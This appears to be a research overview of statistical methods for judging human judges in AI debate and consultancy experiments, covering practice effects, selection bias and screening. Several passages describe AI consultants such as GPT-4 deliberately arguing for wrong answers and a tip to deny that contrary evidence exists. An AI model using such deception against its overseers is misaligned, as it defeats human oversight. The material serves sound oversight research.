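The result for the top half is also hard to interpret, since some people may be in it because they judged few debates. A judge with fewer than ten debates can reach 90% only with a perfect record, because one mistake in nine debates lowers accuracy to 89%. A judge of average skill with four debates has a perfect record half the time.

A fairer test is to use half of each judge's sessions to pick the best judges, then measure their accuracy in the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over, so any remaining advantage is a fair estimate of their extra skill.

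### Telling skill from trust

In consultancy, a judge can be right for reasons that have little to do with skill. A judge who trusts every consultant will be right whenever the consultant is honest and wrong whenever the consultant is dishonest. A judge who trusts none of them has the opposite record but is no better at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, separates these two aspects of a judge's decisions. Let *H* be the share of honest consultants that the judge believes and *F* the share of dishonest ones. Then:

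sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

leaning = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Sensitivity, usually written *d*′, is zero for a judge who can't tell honest consultants from dishonest ones. Leaning is negative for a trusting judge and positive for a suspicious one. The three judges in the table are invented, and half of their consultants are honest.

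| Judge | Believes honest consultants | Believes dishonest consultants | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Trusting | 93% | 55% | 69% | 1.35 | −0.8 |
| Suspicious | 45% | 7% | 69% | 1.35 | 0.8 |

All three judges are equally good at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones, but the neutral judge is right six points more often. The trusting judge could gain those six points by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at spotting lies. A Rasch model based only on right and wrong decisions would wrongly attribute the difference to skill.

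Khan and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy with honest consultants and with dishonest ones, but this average still combines sensitivity and leaning. They chose not to give every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants, because a judge who had believed the first few might have doubted the rest just to even out the numbers.

Differences in leaning could explain why judges' accuracy in that study varied much more with dishonest consultants than with honest ones, because judges who lean toward trust all score close to 100% with honest consultants but can differ a lot with dishonest ones. Differences in sensitivity could also contribute. A researcher can check whether the judges who do best with honest consultants do worst with dishonest ones, which would point to leaning. If the same judges do well with both, sensitivity is the better explanation.

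In the NYU results, judges' leaning clearly differed between human and AI consultants. If half of the 96 human consultants were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones.

| Consultant | Believed when honest | Believed when dishonest | Sensitivity | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

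Judges tended to trust the human consultants and distrust GPT-4. If the sessions were independent, the difference in leaning would be about three standard errors, while the difference in sensitivity would be less than one. This is good evidence that judges were more suspicious of GPT-4, but little evidence that they were better at telling when it was lying. Their suspicion can partly explain why they did worse with an honest GPT-4 than with a dishonest one. These figures combine all the judges' decisions, and the judges may have differed considerably.

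People don't necessarily distrust AI in other settings. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used an item-response model to study how able people believe AI systems and other people to be. Its 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how many they and another participant or an AI system had got right. Those who received no feedback expected the AI system to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions per set, compared with 0.8 for another person. The researchers had chosen AI systems that performed about as well as the people in each topic, so the higher expectations did not reflect a real advantage. These participants were estimating knowledge, not honesty. An NYU judge could consider GPT-4 knowledgeable and still suspect it of lying, especially after catching it in a clumsy lie.

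Leaning matters less in debate because a judge can't believe both sides. The closest equivalent is a preference for whichever answer appears first. Khan and colleagues put the answers in random order for each transcript and found little of this bias in human judges, but much more in weak AI judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Researchers can estimate sensitivity and leaning with a mixed-effects model that uses the consultant's honesty to predict whether the judge believes the consultant, rather than whether the judge is right. Each judge's random intercept measures how much the judge trusts consultants (leaning), and the random slope measures how well the judge distinguishes honest from dishonest ones (sensitivity). Partial pooling gives usable estimates even for judges who believed every honest consultant they met, for whom *z* would be infinite.

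### Skill alone and skill with AI

Item-response models have shown that people's ability to solve problems alone differs from their ability to solve them with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used such a model to estimate separately how skilled each of 667 people was alone and with AI, adjusting for task difficulty. Participants performed 29 percentage points better with GPT-4o than alone, and 23 points better with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

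*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) compared a model with two separate skills to a model with one. The two-skill model was expected to predict new answers better, by about five standard errors. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better when working with AI, but not when working alone.

This suggests that a test of how well people answer questions unaided may be a poor way to choose judges. But the AI models in the study were helping people solve problems, whereas a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The skills needed to get good help from an AI model may differ from those needed to catch it misleading someone.

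Separating the two skills requires data on the same questions with and without AI. *ChatBench* includes answers from people alone, AI models alone and people working with AI on 396 questions. Its 144,000 answers average more than 360 per question, compared with about 20 in the human test by Khan and colleagues. The accuracy of an AI model working alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it.

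No published oversight experiment appears to have fitted a standard item-response model to human judges' right and wrong decisions in debate or consultancy. The model in *Confirmation bias* comes closest, but it does not concern right and wrong decisions, and the NYU model has no question effect. Khan and colleagues' human data are the most suitable for a first attempt, because all the judges answered the same test questions and the protocols were balanced across them. Such a model would give better estimates of question difficulty and of how much judges differ, even if 47 test sessions per judge are too few to rank the judges reliably.

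## Counting experience and separating novices from veterans

The models described so far treat each judge's skill as constant throughout a study. If judges improve with practice, researchers can add a measure of experience to the model. They have to decide what counts as experience and check that an apparent effect of practice isn't just a difference in skill between people who judged a few sessions and people who judged many.

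### What to count

The simplest measure of experience is the number of earlier sessions a judge has completed under any protocol. It works well if judging is mostly one general skill, such as noticing when an expert dodges a question. Counting only sessions under the same protocol is better if each protocol needs its own techniques. For example, a debate judge can wait for one debater to attack the other's evidence, while a consultancy judge has to find missing evidence alone.

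A model can include both counts:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁C + β₂ ln(1 + all earlier sessions) + β₃ ln(1 + earlier sessions under this protocol) + uⱼ

As before, C is 1 in a consultancy and 0 in a debate, and uⱼ is the judge effect. β₂ is the benefit of any practice, and β₃ is the extra benefit of practice with the protocol in use. To separate the two, researchers need judges who tried the protocols in different orders. If everyone judges ten debates and then ten consultancies, the total count and the count for the current protocol rise together within each protocol, which makes it hard to tell which one matters.

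Education researchers also have to choose which past attempts to count when they predict whether a student will get the next question right. *Assessing the Performance of Online Students* (2021) compares counts of a student's earlier attempts at all questions, at questions on the same skill, and at the same question. The last count is no use in most oversight experiments, where a judge sees each question only once.

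If judges learn the right answer after some sessions but not others, sessions with feedback should be counted separately. The model then has one term for the number of earlier sessions with feedback and another for the number without. At NYU, judges learned the right answer at the end of every session, so practice with feedback can't be compared there with practice without it.

Some education models count earlier successes and failures separately because students may learn different amounts from each, as *Predicting Performance During Tutoring with Models of Recent Performance* (2015) explains. A judge may likewise learn more from a mistake than from a correct decision. But skilled judges accumulate successes faster, so a count of successes partly measures the skill they started with. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020) separates measures that depend on the results of earlier practice from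 those that depend only on its amount and timing. Measures of amount and timing are safer for estimating the effect of practice. They include the time since the last session, which could matter if judges take weeks off.

Experience from outside a study, such as competitive debating, doesn't change during the study, so it enters the model as a single value per judge, perhaps years of debating. Researchers can estimate its effect only by comparing judges with one another. At NYU, that comparison would depend on three participants without a background in debating or legal argument, all of them members of the research team.

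Judges can also bring experience from an earlier experiment. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program tried to identify the correct output of a piece of code with help from AI debaters or an AI consultant. They had already worked on Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, so they needed little new instruction. Counting experience only from the start of the pilots would class them as complete novices, even though the judges in Khan and colleagues' final test had each made over 100 decisions before that test began. Across both pilots, the five judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates. The researchers attributed the high accuracy in consultancies to AI models that argued poorly for wrong answers. The judges' earlier practice may also have helped, but there were too few sessions to tell.

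### Why the logarithm

Judges probably learn more from their second session than from their fiftieth. The model allows for this by using ln(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of earlier sessions. Going from no earlier sessions to one adds 0.69 to this term, while going from 49 to 50 adds only 0.02. The 1 is included because zero has no logarithm. Practice multiplies a judge's odds of being right by (1 + *n*) raised to the power of the term's coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.2, ten earlier sessions multiply the odds by about 1.6 and 50 multiply them by about 2.2.

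A model that uses the raw count of sessions assumes that every session adds the same amount, so the estimated benefit can depend on how long people practised. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-known finding that students start at very different levels but learn at similar rates. The finding came from a mixed-effects model in which each student's log-odds of success rise linearly with the number of earlier attempts at a skill. The records cover 1.3 million attempts by about 7,000 students, some of whom made only a few attempts at a skill while others made hundreds.

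Lee and colleagues refitted the same model using only the first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the average learning rate rose by a median of 18%, and the estimated spread of learning rates between students by a median of 118%. The spread of starting levels hardly changed. A straight line through the early part of a learning curve is steeper than one through the whole curve, which would explain at least part of these increases. Lee and colleagues claim only that the estimate depends heavily on which attempts the model includes, not that students really do learn at very different rates.

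They did not test whether a logarithm would solve the problem. It should help if learning slows steadily, but judges may also improve suddenly after one memorable mistake, or stop improving. Researchers can check by refitting their model to each judge's first ten sessions. If the estimated benefit of practice changes a lot, probably either the curve has the wrong shape or the judges who continued differ from those who stopped.

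### When practice helps more in one protocol

Practice may improve consultancy judges more than debate judges, because they have no second expert to help them. An experience-by-protocol term allows for this. In an invented example, where *n* is the number of earlier sessions of any kind, the fitted model is:

log-odds = 1.2 − 0.8C + 0.2 ln(1 + *n*) + 0.1C × ln(1 + *n*)

The last term, experience by protocol, makes the coefficient for practice 0.2 in debate and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 in consultancy. The −0.8 is now the disadvantage of consultancy only for a first-time judge, because ln(1 + *n*) is zero in the first session.

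| Earlier sessions | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 60% | 17 points |
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| 50 | 88% | 83% | 5 points |

A team that tested first-time judges would report more than three times the benefit of a team that tested veterans. Only part of the narrowing comes from the experience-by-protocol term. Without it, the gap would still shrink from 17 points to 11, because judges near 100% accuracy have less room to improve. Researchers who want to know whether practice changes the value of debate should therefore look at the term as well as the percentages.

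The difference between the novices' gap and the veterans' gap is hard to estimate. If each group accounts for half the sessions, the standard error of this difference is about twice that of the overall gap. For the NYU study, it would be about 0.7 in log-odds, as large as the estimated effect of consultancy.

### Improvement that nobody made

Suppose a study has 20 judges whose skill never changes. Ten are right 70% of the time and stop after five sessions. The other ten are right 90% of the time and continue for 30 sessions in total.

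| Sessions | Weaker judges right | Stronger judges right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 80% |
| 6 to 30 | – | 225 of 250 | 90% |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% because the weaker judges have left, even though nobody has learned anything. A graph of accuracy against experience would look like a learning curve, and a statistical model with a term for experience but none for the individual judge would show a benefit from practice.

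*Improvement or selection?* (2017) found a similar pattern in students' views about experimental physics. Average questionnaire scores rose steadily from earlier lab courses to later ones. After following the same students from one course to the next, the researchers concluded that selection explained most, and perhaps all, of the rise.

Selection can also hide learning. Many tutoring programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so struggling students make most of the later attempts. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which learning curves looked flat for the whole class but showed learning in about 70% of the skills when students were separated into subgroups. The same could happen in an oversight experiment if a team moves its best judges to other work.

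### Comparing judges with themselves

To separate practice from selection, researchers can split experience into two parts. Write *x* for ln(1 + *n*) in a given session and *x̄*ⱼ for judge *j*'s average *x* over all of that judge's sessions:

log-odds = β₀ + β_W(*x* − *x̄*ⱼ) + β_B*x̄*ⱼ + uⱼ

The within-judge coefficient, β_W, compares a judge's later sessions with the same judge's earlier ones. The between-judge coefficient, β_B, compares judges who did many sessions with judges who did few. In the invented study, the average *x* is 0.96 for the weaker judges and 2.49 for the stronger ones, and their log-odds are 0.85 and 2.20. β_B is therefore (2.20 − 0.85) / (2.49 − 0.96), or about 0.88. β_W is zero, which is correct because the whole rise comes from which judges stayed.

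If judges learn, busy judges are more accurate partly because they have practiced more, so β_B reflects both practice and selection. The difference between β_B and β_W therefore measures selection better than β_B alone. A model with a judge effect but no split gives a single coefficient between β_B and β_W, because partial pooling leaves some of the skill difference unexplained.

Comparing novices with veterans can't separate the effect of practice from anything else that changes during a study. If the debaters become more persuasive while the judges become more skilled, the two changes can cancel out. Adding the date to the model helps only if judges start at different times, so that novices and veterans are judging in the same week.

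The split also fails if people stop because of their results. If every judge has a constant 80% chance of being right and quits after the first mistake, each judge's record ends with an error, and β_W is negative, as if practice made judges worse. An ordinary judge effect without the split works better in this case, provided the rest of the model is right, because the results that made people stop are in the data. The split works better when people stop according to their underlying skill, as in the earlier example. Researchers often don't know which case they have.

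A third difficulty is dropout, because only the judges who stay provide data on later sessions. Lee and colleagues found faster average learning in short practice records than in long ones in all nine datasets they compared. In one geometry dataset, the learning rate was 0.284 log-odds per attempt for records of up to ten attempts and 0.127 for longer ones. Part of this difference is probably because learning slows with practice, but people who stop early may also learn differently. Statisticians can model accuracy and dropout together, but they then have to make assumptions about why people leave. It is easier to agree on the same number of sessions with every judge in advance and keep as many judges as possible to the end.

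None of this applies when each person judges only once. Carro and colleagues chose that design partly so that one debate couldn't influence how a participant judged the next. Their results describe first-time judges and don't include the repeat judgments by the same person needed to measure the effect of practice.

### Novice and veteran cut-offs

Dividing judges into "novices" and "veterans" at a cut-off puts some very different judges in the same group and separates some very similar ones, although many readers would find the two groups easier to compare than a coefficient is to interpret. Suppose a team with the invented consultancy results above defines veterans as judges with at least ten earlier sessions. A first-time judge (60%) and one with nine earlier sessions (75%) are both novices, while a judge with ten is a veteran despite being only half a percentage point better than the judge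 with nine.

Dividing judges into two groups also wastes data. If the log of experience is normally distributed and log-odds rise linearly with it, a split at the median keeps only 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the effect of practice, which is equivalent to discarding about a third of the sessions. Trying several cut-offs and reporting the one with the clearest difference also makes researchers more likely to mistake chance for an effect.

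Predicted accuracies at chosen levels of experience are just as readable. The researcher fits the model to the full counts, then calculates the log-odds at 0, 10 and 50 earlier sessions for a judge of average skill on a question of average difficulty. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts these to percentages, like those in the table above. In a model with the split, *x̄*ⱼ should stay at the group's average while *x* changes, so that the predictions exclude the difference between people who stay and people who leave.

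Each prediction for a given level of experience needs a margin of error and the number of judges who reached that level. If the 413 NYU sessions had been shared equally, each participant would have judged about 22. A prediction for a judge with 50 sessions would depend on a few unusually busy people, or on extrapolation if no one judged that many.

A simple split is still useful when judges fall into two distinct groups by experience, for instance if half are new recruits and the others have each judged hundreds of sessions, or when a rule defines the groups, such as whether a judge has completed a training course. A very small study may have too little data to fit a curve, and a cut-off chosen before seeing the results is then a reasonable compromise. Plotting accuracy for several bands of experience is a good way to check any fitted curve.

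### Practice and timing at New York University

The NYU team collected its data from February to August 2023, after pilots the previous autumn. The consultancy protocol was not ready until June, and the team added AI debaters to the platform in July. The regular review meetings mostly covered these newer settings. Comparing human debate with human consultancy therefore also compares sessions from different stages of the judges' training.

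This could favour debate. The advice from the meetings shows that consultancy judges had special techniques to learn. One was to present the consultant with their own version of the story in favour of the other answer, which pushes even an honest consultant to look for evidence against that version. Another was to ask for more text around particular quotations, or from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned. Judges who hadn't yet learned these techniques probably made mistakes they would later have avoided.

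It could also favour consultancy. The debates include the first scored sessions of everyone who started judging before June, whereas many of the consultancy judges already had months of practice in reading short quotations and estimating their own confidence, though new people hired over the summer did not. In the error analysis, judges had stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong, compared with 8% of the consultancies they got wrong. They may have learned by the summer not to decide too soon, though judges may simply ask more questions when there is only one consultant.

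The model with two counts gives an idea of which effect is larger. In a simplified schedule, each judge decides eight debates and then five consultancies, numbers close to the NYU averages.

| Average experience | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + all earlier sessions) | 1.33 | 2.39 |
| ln(1 + earlier sessions under this protocol) | 1.33 | 0.96 |

Consultancy judges are ahead by 1.06 in general practice and behind by 0.37 in practice with the protocol. The timing favours debate only if β₃ is nearly three times β₂, which would mean that little of what judges learn in debates carries over to consultancy. If both coefficients were 0.2, the timing would favour consultancy by about 0.14 in log-odds, and debate's true advantage would be slightly larger than the estimated 0.7. These figures are only a rough guide because the real schedule was less tidy and the pilots gave some participants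 practice before February.

The experts were gaining practice too. By June, many of the consultants had spent months defending wrong answers in debates, and judges and dishonest consultants both received advice at the meetings. One tip for dishonest consultants was to deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. In a debate, the honest side also improves with practice and can expose such a lie, but in consultancy the judge has no honest expert to help. The experts' practice therefore probably made consultancy look worse than it would have in February. If future AI consultants are highly skilled at deception, though, the practised consultants may be the more realistic test.

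An unpublished check suggests that the judges' practice doesn't explain the whole gap. Dan Valentine, a co-author of Khan and colleagues' study, wrote in an online discussion that the team had run its GPT-4 judge on the NYU transcripts of human debates and consultancies. GPT-4 was also more accurate with debates than with consultancies, even though it didn't have the human judges' practice. However, the transcripts contain the questions the human judges asked, so GPT-4 would have benefited from any skill they had in drawing out evidence. The transcripts also contain arguments by the same debaters and consultants, who had practice in arguing for wrong answers.

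The AI settings came last, and judges were still learning how to handle GPT-4. They found that its responses often revealed when it was defending the wrong answer if they asked about the other answer or for a summary of the whole story. With a few more weeks of practice, most judges might have learned these techniques, and the large estimated variation between judges in AI consultancy could have shrunk.

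Michael and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every session so that judges would learn from their mistakes and become as effective as possible. With limited data, they hoped to get close to a Nash equilibrium, where no participant could do better by changing strategy alone. This is a sensible aim for testing what debate can achieve, since it is less interesting to learn that a protocol fails when people use it badly. A slide about the study from *alignment workshop 2023* (2023) describes "a fairly intensive many-month effort" and suggests that there may be few easy gains in accuracy left on these stories.

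But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that people who supervise a deployed AI system won't necessarily have this feedback, and supervisors can't have it on questions that nobody can answer. Without it, they might never reach 84% accuracy, however many sessions they judge.

Some of what the NYU judges learned may also have been about one another. After filling in their feedback forms, they saw who had taken part in the session. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researchers had hired about half of the university's debate team, so many participants had probably heard each other argue before the study began. Learning to recognise a particular debater's bluffs does not help a judge assess a stranger.

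The public dataset may allow a better test of the effect of timing. If enough human debates took place after June, a researcher could compare them with consultancies from the same weeks, when the judges had the same amount of general practice. Debate judges would still have had more practice with their own protocol, which could favor debate. A gap that disappeared would therefore be strong evidence against debate's advantage, while one that remained would be only moderate evidence for it.

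## Screening and training judges before the test

A research team can raise judge skill before its main test by training recruits and keeping only the best. Khan and colleagues did both, and only 953 (15%) of the 6,476 human decisions they collected belong to their final test. The training and screening probably made the results less noisy, but they apply directly only to people who would have passed the same screening.

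### From 30 recruits to 21 judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each recruit judged 24 easy questions about magazine articles, six under each of the four protocols, and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, each judged 24 of the hard science fiction questions without learning the answers.

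The team wanted a procedure that would still work when nobody knows the right answers to the hard questions, so it did not screen people on accuracy. Instead, it removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and everyone whose written explanations it rated as low quality. This eliminated nine of the 30 people. The bottom quarter was seven or eight people, so only one or two can have been removed for their explanations alone.

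During training, recruits saw a score designed to reward honest confidence ratings, but many concluded that the best strategy was to always report the highest confidence. The team removed the score and had the remaining judges play an online calibration game for an hour or two.

The 21 judges then spent five weeks on seven batches of questions while the team tried out different AI debaters, instructions and argument lengths. In one batch, the team let consultants write twice as much as each debater, to check that debate wasn't winning only because its transcripts were longer. Debate beat consultancy in every batch where the team compared them.

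These weeks gave the judges practice but no feedback. Accuracy in static debate was between 86% and 92% in every experiment with GPT-4 debaters. It was 88% in the final test, at most two points higher than in any earlier batch. These results show no sign of a large practice effect, but the questions and debaters changed from batch to batch, which could have hidden one.

### Results by decision and by judge

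In the final test, each judge had four weeks to answer 47 questions. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, or 161 of the 953 decisions overall. In a separate experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40% of the time.

The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy had a p-value of 0.001 in the static versions and 0.048 in the interactive ones. Khan and colleagues do not name the test they used. They plot accuracy for each judge, but their headline percentages are shares of all decisions. With about 238 decisions per protocol, a test that treats decisions as independent would give these p-values if the gaps were about 11 and 7 percentage points, which roughly fits the overall gap of 10.

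If they did use such a test, it did not account for differences in how much each judge benefits from debate. Differences in overall skill mostly cancel out, because every judge used both protocols about equally. But if the benefit varied as much as the New York University (NYU) model estimated, the standard errors would be about 10% larger and the p-values would be about 0.003 and 0.07. The interactive comparison would then no longer be significant on its own. The combined result is much stronger, because a gap of 10 points over all 953 decisions would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

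### How much screening can raise accuracy

The average gain in skill from screening depends on three things:

gain = *i* × *r* × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of skill among the recruits, and *r* is the correlation between skill and the screening score. The selection intensity, *i*, is how many standard deviations the average skill of the people kept would be above the average of all recruits if the screening were perfect. Khan and colleagues kept 70% of their recruits, which gives an *i* of 0.5 if skill follows a bell curve.

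Screening is more useful when judges differ more in skill. Suppose a typical recruit is right 85% of the time. If the spread of skill is 0.45 in log-odds, the NYU model's estimate for human debate, perfect screening adds about 0.22 to the log-odds and raises accuracy to 88%. If the spread is 1.7, the estimate for AI consultancy, it adds 0.85 and raises accuracy to 93%.

No team can screen perfectly, because 24 decisions are too few to measure skill well. The table shows approximate results for this invented pool of recruits.

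| Spread of skill | Perfect screening | Accuracy on 24 questions | Agreement on 24 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 88% | 87% | 86% |
| 1.7 | 93% | 92% | 92% |

Screening on agreement achieves less than screening on accuracy because the majority is sometimes wrong. Let *p* be a judge's accuracy and *q* the chance that the majority is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, then on questions with two answers:

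agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

When the majority is right 90% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy agrees with it 82% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy agrees 74% of the time. The gap between the two judges shrinks from ten points to eight, while luck affects their scores as much as before. The last column of the table assumes a majority that is right 90% of the time.

Judges' mistakes are often correlated. If most judges get a hard question wrong, the one who gets it right loses a point for disagreeing. A recruit who by chance met unusually many dishonest consultants would also probably have disagreed with the majority more often.

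Khan and colleagues later found that ranking the recruits by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement, which suggests that the majority was usually right. But both rankings appear to come from the same 24 decisions, so a lucky recruit would do well in both. A better check would be whether either ranking predicted accuracy in the final test.

These calculations assume that skill follows a bell curve, so they understate the value of screening if a few recruits aren't trying. Suppose that 27 of 30 recruits are right 85% of the time and the other three guess. The average accuracy of all 30 is 81.5%. Over 24 questions, a guesser will agree with the majority about 12 times and a serious judge about 19 times, so screening on agreement will usually catch the guessers and bring the average back to about 85%.

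Better judges also can't correct every mistake. When Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong decisions in debates, they found that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly in 67% of them, and the judge had misread or overlooked something in 25%. Preventing all of those judge errors would raise debate accuracy only from 88% to about 91%. In consultancy, the main problem was a failure to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which contributed to 74% of the errors. In static consultancy, however, GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions, so a more skilled human judge might have been more suspicious of the consultant but could not have asked for the missing passage.

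Discarding uncertain decisions can raise accuracy more than removing weak judges. In static debate, Khan and colleagues kept only the decisions in which the judge was at least 75% confident. These covered 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them, but this filtering leaves the other 35%, which are probably the hardest, without an answer.

### Higher accuracy without a larger gap

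Screening can raise accuracy under both protocols and still reduce debate's advantage. The NYU model estimated that judges differ more in consultancy than in debate, so removing the weakest would help consultancy more. If a team could perfectly measure each recruit's average skill across the two protocols and keep the best 70%, the NYU estimates imply these results for a typical judge:

| | Debate | Consultancy | Gap |
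|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 86% | 75% | 11 points |
| After screening | 88% | 81% | 7 points |

On these figures, the ten-point gap that Khan and colleagues found would underestimate debate's benefit for unscreened judges. But among AI judges, the weakest sometimes gained least from debate. If the same is true of people, removing the weakest recruits would increase the gap, and the ten-point figure would overestimate the benefit for unscreened judges.

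The screening week could provide some evidence on this. All 30 recruits judged hard questions under all four protocols, which should have produced about 360 debates and 360 consultancies. Comparing the gap for all 30 with the gap for the 21 who stayed would show roughly what the screening changed. The comparison would make the 21 look somewhat better than they are, because the team chose them for their performance that week.

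### The case for and against screening

The best argument for screening is that a developer supervising a real AI system would also train its reviewers and dismiss careless ones. A test with untrained recruits could make a good protocol look useless because some of them misunderstood the task. Khan and colleagues' procedure is also realistic, since it needs correct answers only for the easy training questions.

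Screening should also reduce noise, though probably not by much if everyone is making an effort. Perfect screening would reduce the spread in the remaining judges' skill by about 30%. Screening on agreement over 24 questions would reduce it by only about 6% if the spread started at 0.45.

The argument against screening is that the results then show how well the protocol works only for people who pass, not for ordinary recruits or reviewers selected in some other way. Selecting judges by their agreement with the majority is also risky when the majority is often misled, because it favours people who make the usual mistakes. The majority is most likely to be misled on questions that nobody can check, which are the ones oversight is meant for.

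### Less practised judges

Two studies from 2025 used judges with less practice in the protocols they tested. The table compares them with Khan and colleagues' final test.

| Study | Judges | Sessions per judge | Screening | Statistical analysis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | About 45, after more than 100 earlier decisions | Agreement and explanations | Test not named | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
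| Rahman and colleagues | 68 in consultancy, 51 of them in debate | 6.6 consultancies, 8.8 debates | Beliefs and quality of responses, then engagement | Mixed-effects models with a judge effect | Debate 70%, consultancy 60% |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | 192 | 4 | Approval rating of at least 97% on the recruitment platform | Regressions, some with participant and question effects | 69% after talking to an AI model, 73% if also shown arguments for both answers |
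| *Confirmation bias*, main experiment | 106 | 48 | Had completed a small version of the task | T-tests on participants' averages, plus a mixed-effects model | 73% with AI research questions, 74% without |

### Selection between consultancy and debate

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and shortlisted 158. They kept 68, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. All 68 judged consultancies first. The team then chose 51 of them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and only those 51 judged debates. The human judges saw only claims about COVID-19, while AI judges also assessed claims about climate change.

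The debate judges therefore had two advantages besides the protocol, an extra round of screening and earlier practice on consultancies. Keeping 51 of 68 people raises average skill by at most 0.42 standard deviations. With a spread of 0.45, that would lift accuracy from 60% to about 64%, less than half of the ten-point gap. If practice also helped as much as in the earlier invented model, with a coefficient of 0.2 on the log of experience, the two advantages together would raise accuracy to about 70% even if debate itself had no effect.

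That is close to a worst case, because it assumes perfect screening. The answers judges gave before each session suggest a smaller effect. They were right 63.2% of the time before debates and 61.4% before consultancies, so the debate judges started less than two points ahead. Accuracy then rose by 6.9 points in debate and fell by 1.4 in consultancy, a difference of about eight points. However, people chosen for clear reasoning might weigh arguments better without knowing more about COVID-19 beforehand.

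The AI judges are better evidence that debate itself helped, because they had no screening or practice of this kind. All four types of AI judge that Rahman and colleagues tested were more accurate with debate, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B was 19 points more accurate. Screening and practice may well explain part of the ten-point gap among human judges, but probably not all of it.

Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove most of the effect of screening, but not of practice. The combined mixed-effects model makes roughly this comparison, but Rahman and colleagues use it to report how judges' beliefs matter rather than to give an adjusted figure for debate's overall benefit.

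### Practised judges who did no better than the AI

The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people about as many questions as Khan and colleagues' final test, but the results were much less encouraging. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, participants were right 73% or 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

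Participants' written explanations suggest why. When they found nothing that specifically contradicted GPT-4, they often took this as confirmation. On average, their confidence in its answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. A judge who repeated this habit over 48 questions would gain plenty of experience without getting better at catching mistakes.

The experiment was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48 from the AI's research questions, but it found no significant overall difference. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those who received the research questions were slightly less accurate than those who did not (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The 39 people in the second wave showed no such difference. The gap between the waves is small enough to be due to chance, but a team that had stopped after the first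 wave would have reported that the research questions reduced accuracy.

People in the first experiment had less preparation and could talk freely to an AI model. Those who saw no prepared arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly less than the model's own 75%. Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's accuracy. According to the extended version of *Confirmation bias*, reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. This is encouraging for debate, although participants read only one prepared argument for each side and no rebuttals.

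### A second look at an earlier success

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyzes a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The result seemed to show that even a very simple protocol could work. The reanalysis suggests that some of the success came from what participants already knew.

On general knowledge questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one caught an error by questioning the model,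 and its benefit would shrink as models learned what people know.

People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation. The reported t-test also treats the 399 attempts at a question as independent, although the same participants answered several questions. The number of messages made no clear difference on questions about long stories that nobody had time to finish. This fits the explanation, because participants could not have known those answers in advance.

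If this explanation is right, screening on accuracy can select the wrong people. Recruits who score highest on general knowledge questions may do so because they know the most facts, and they could be no better than others at judging an argument about something unfamiliar. Khan and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using obscure fiction that the judges could not read.

### Comparing results across studies

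The more experienced judges in these studies did better in debate, though experience may not explain the difference. Khan and colleagues' judges had made more than 100 decisions before the test and reached 88% in debate, while Rahman and colleagues' judges had done about seven consultancies before their first debate and reached 70%. Without help, the two groups scored similarly, at about 60% and 63%.

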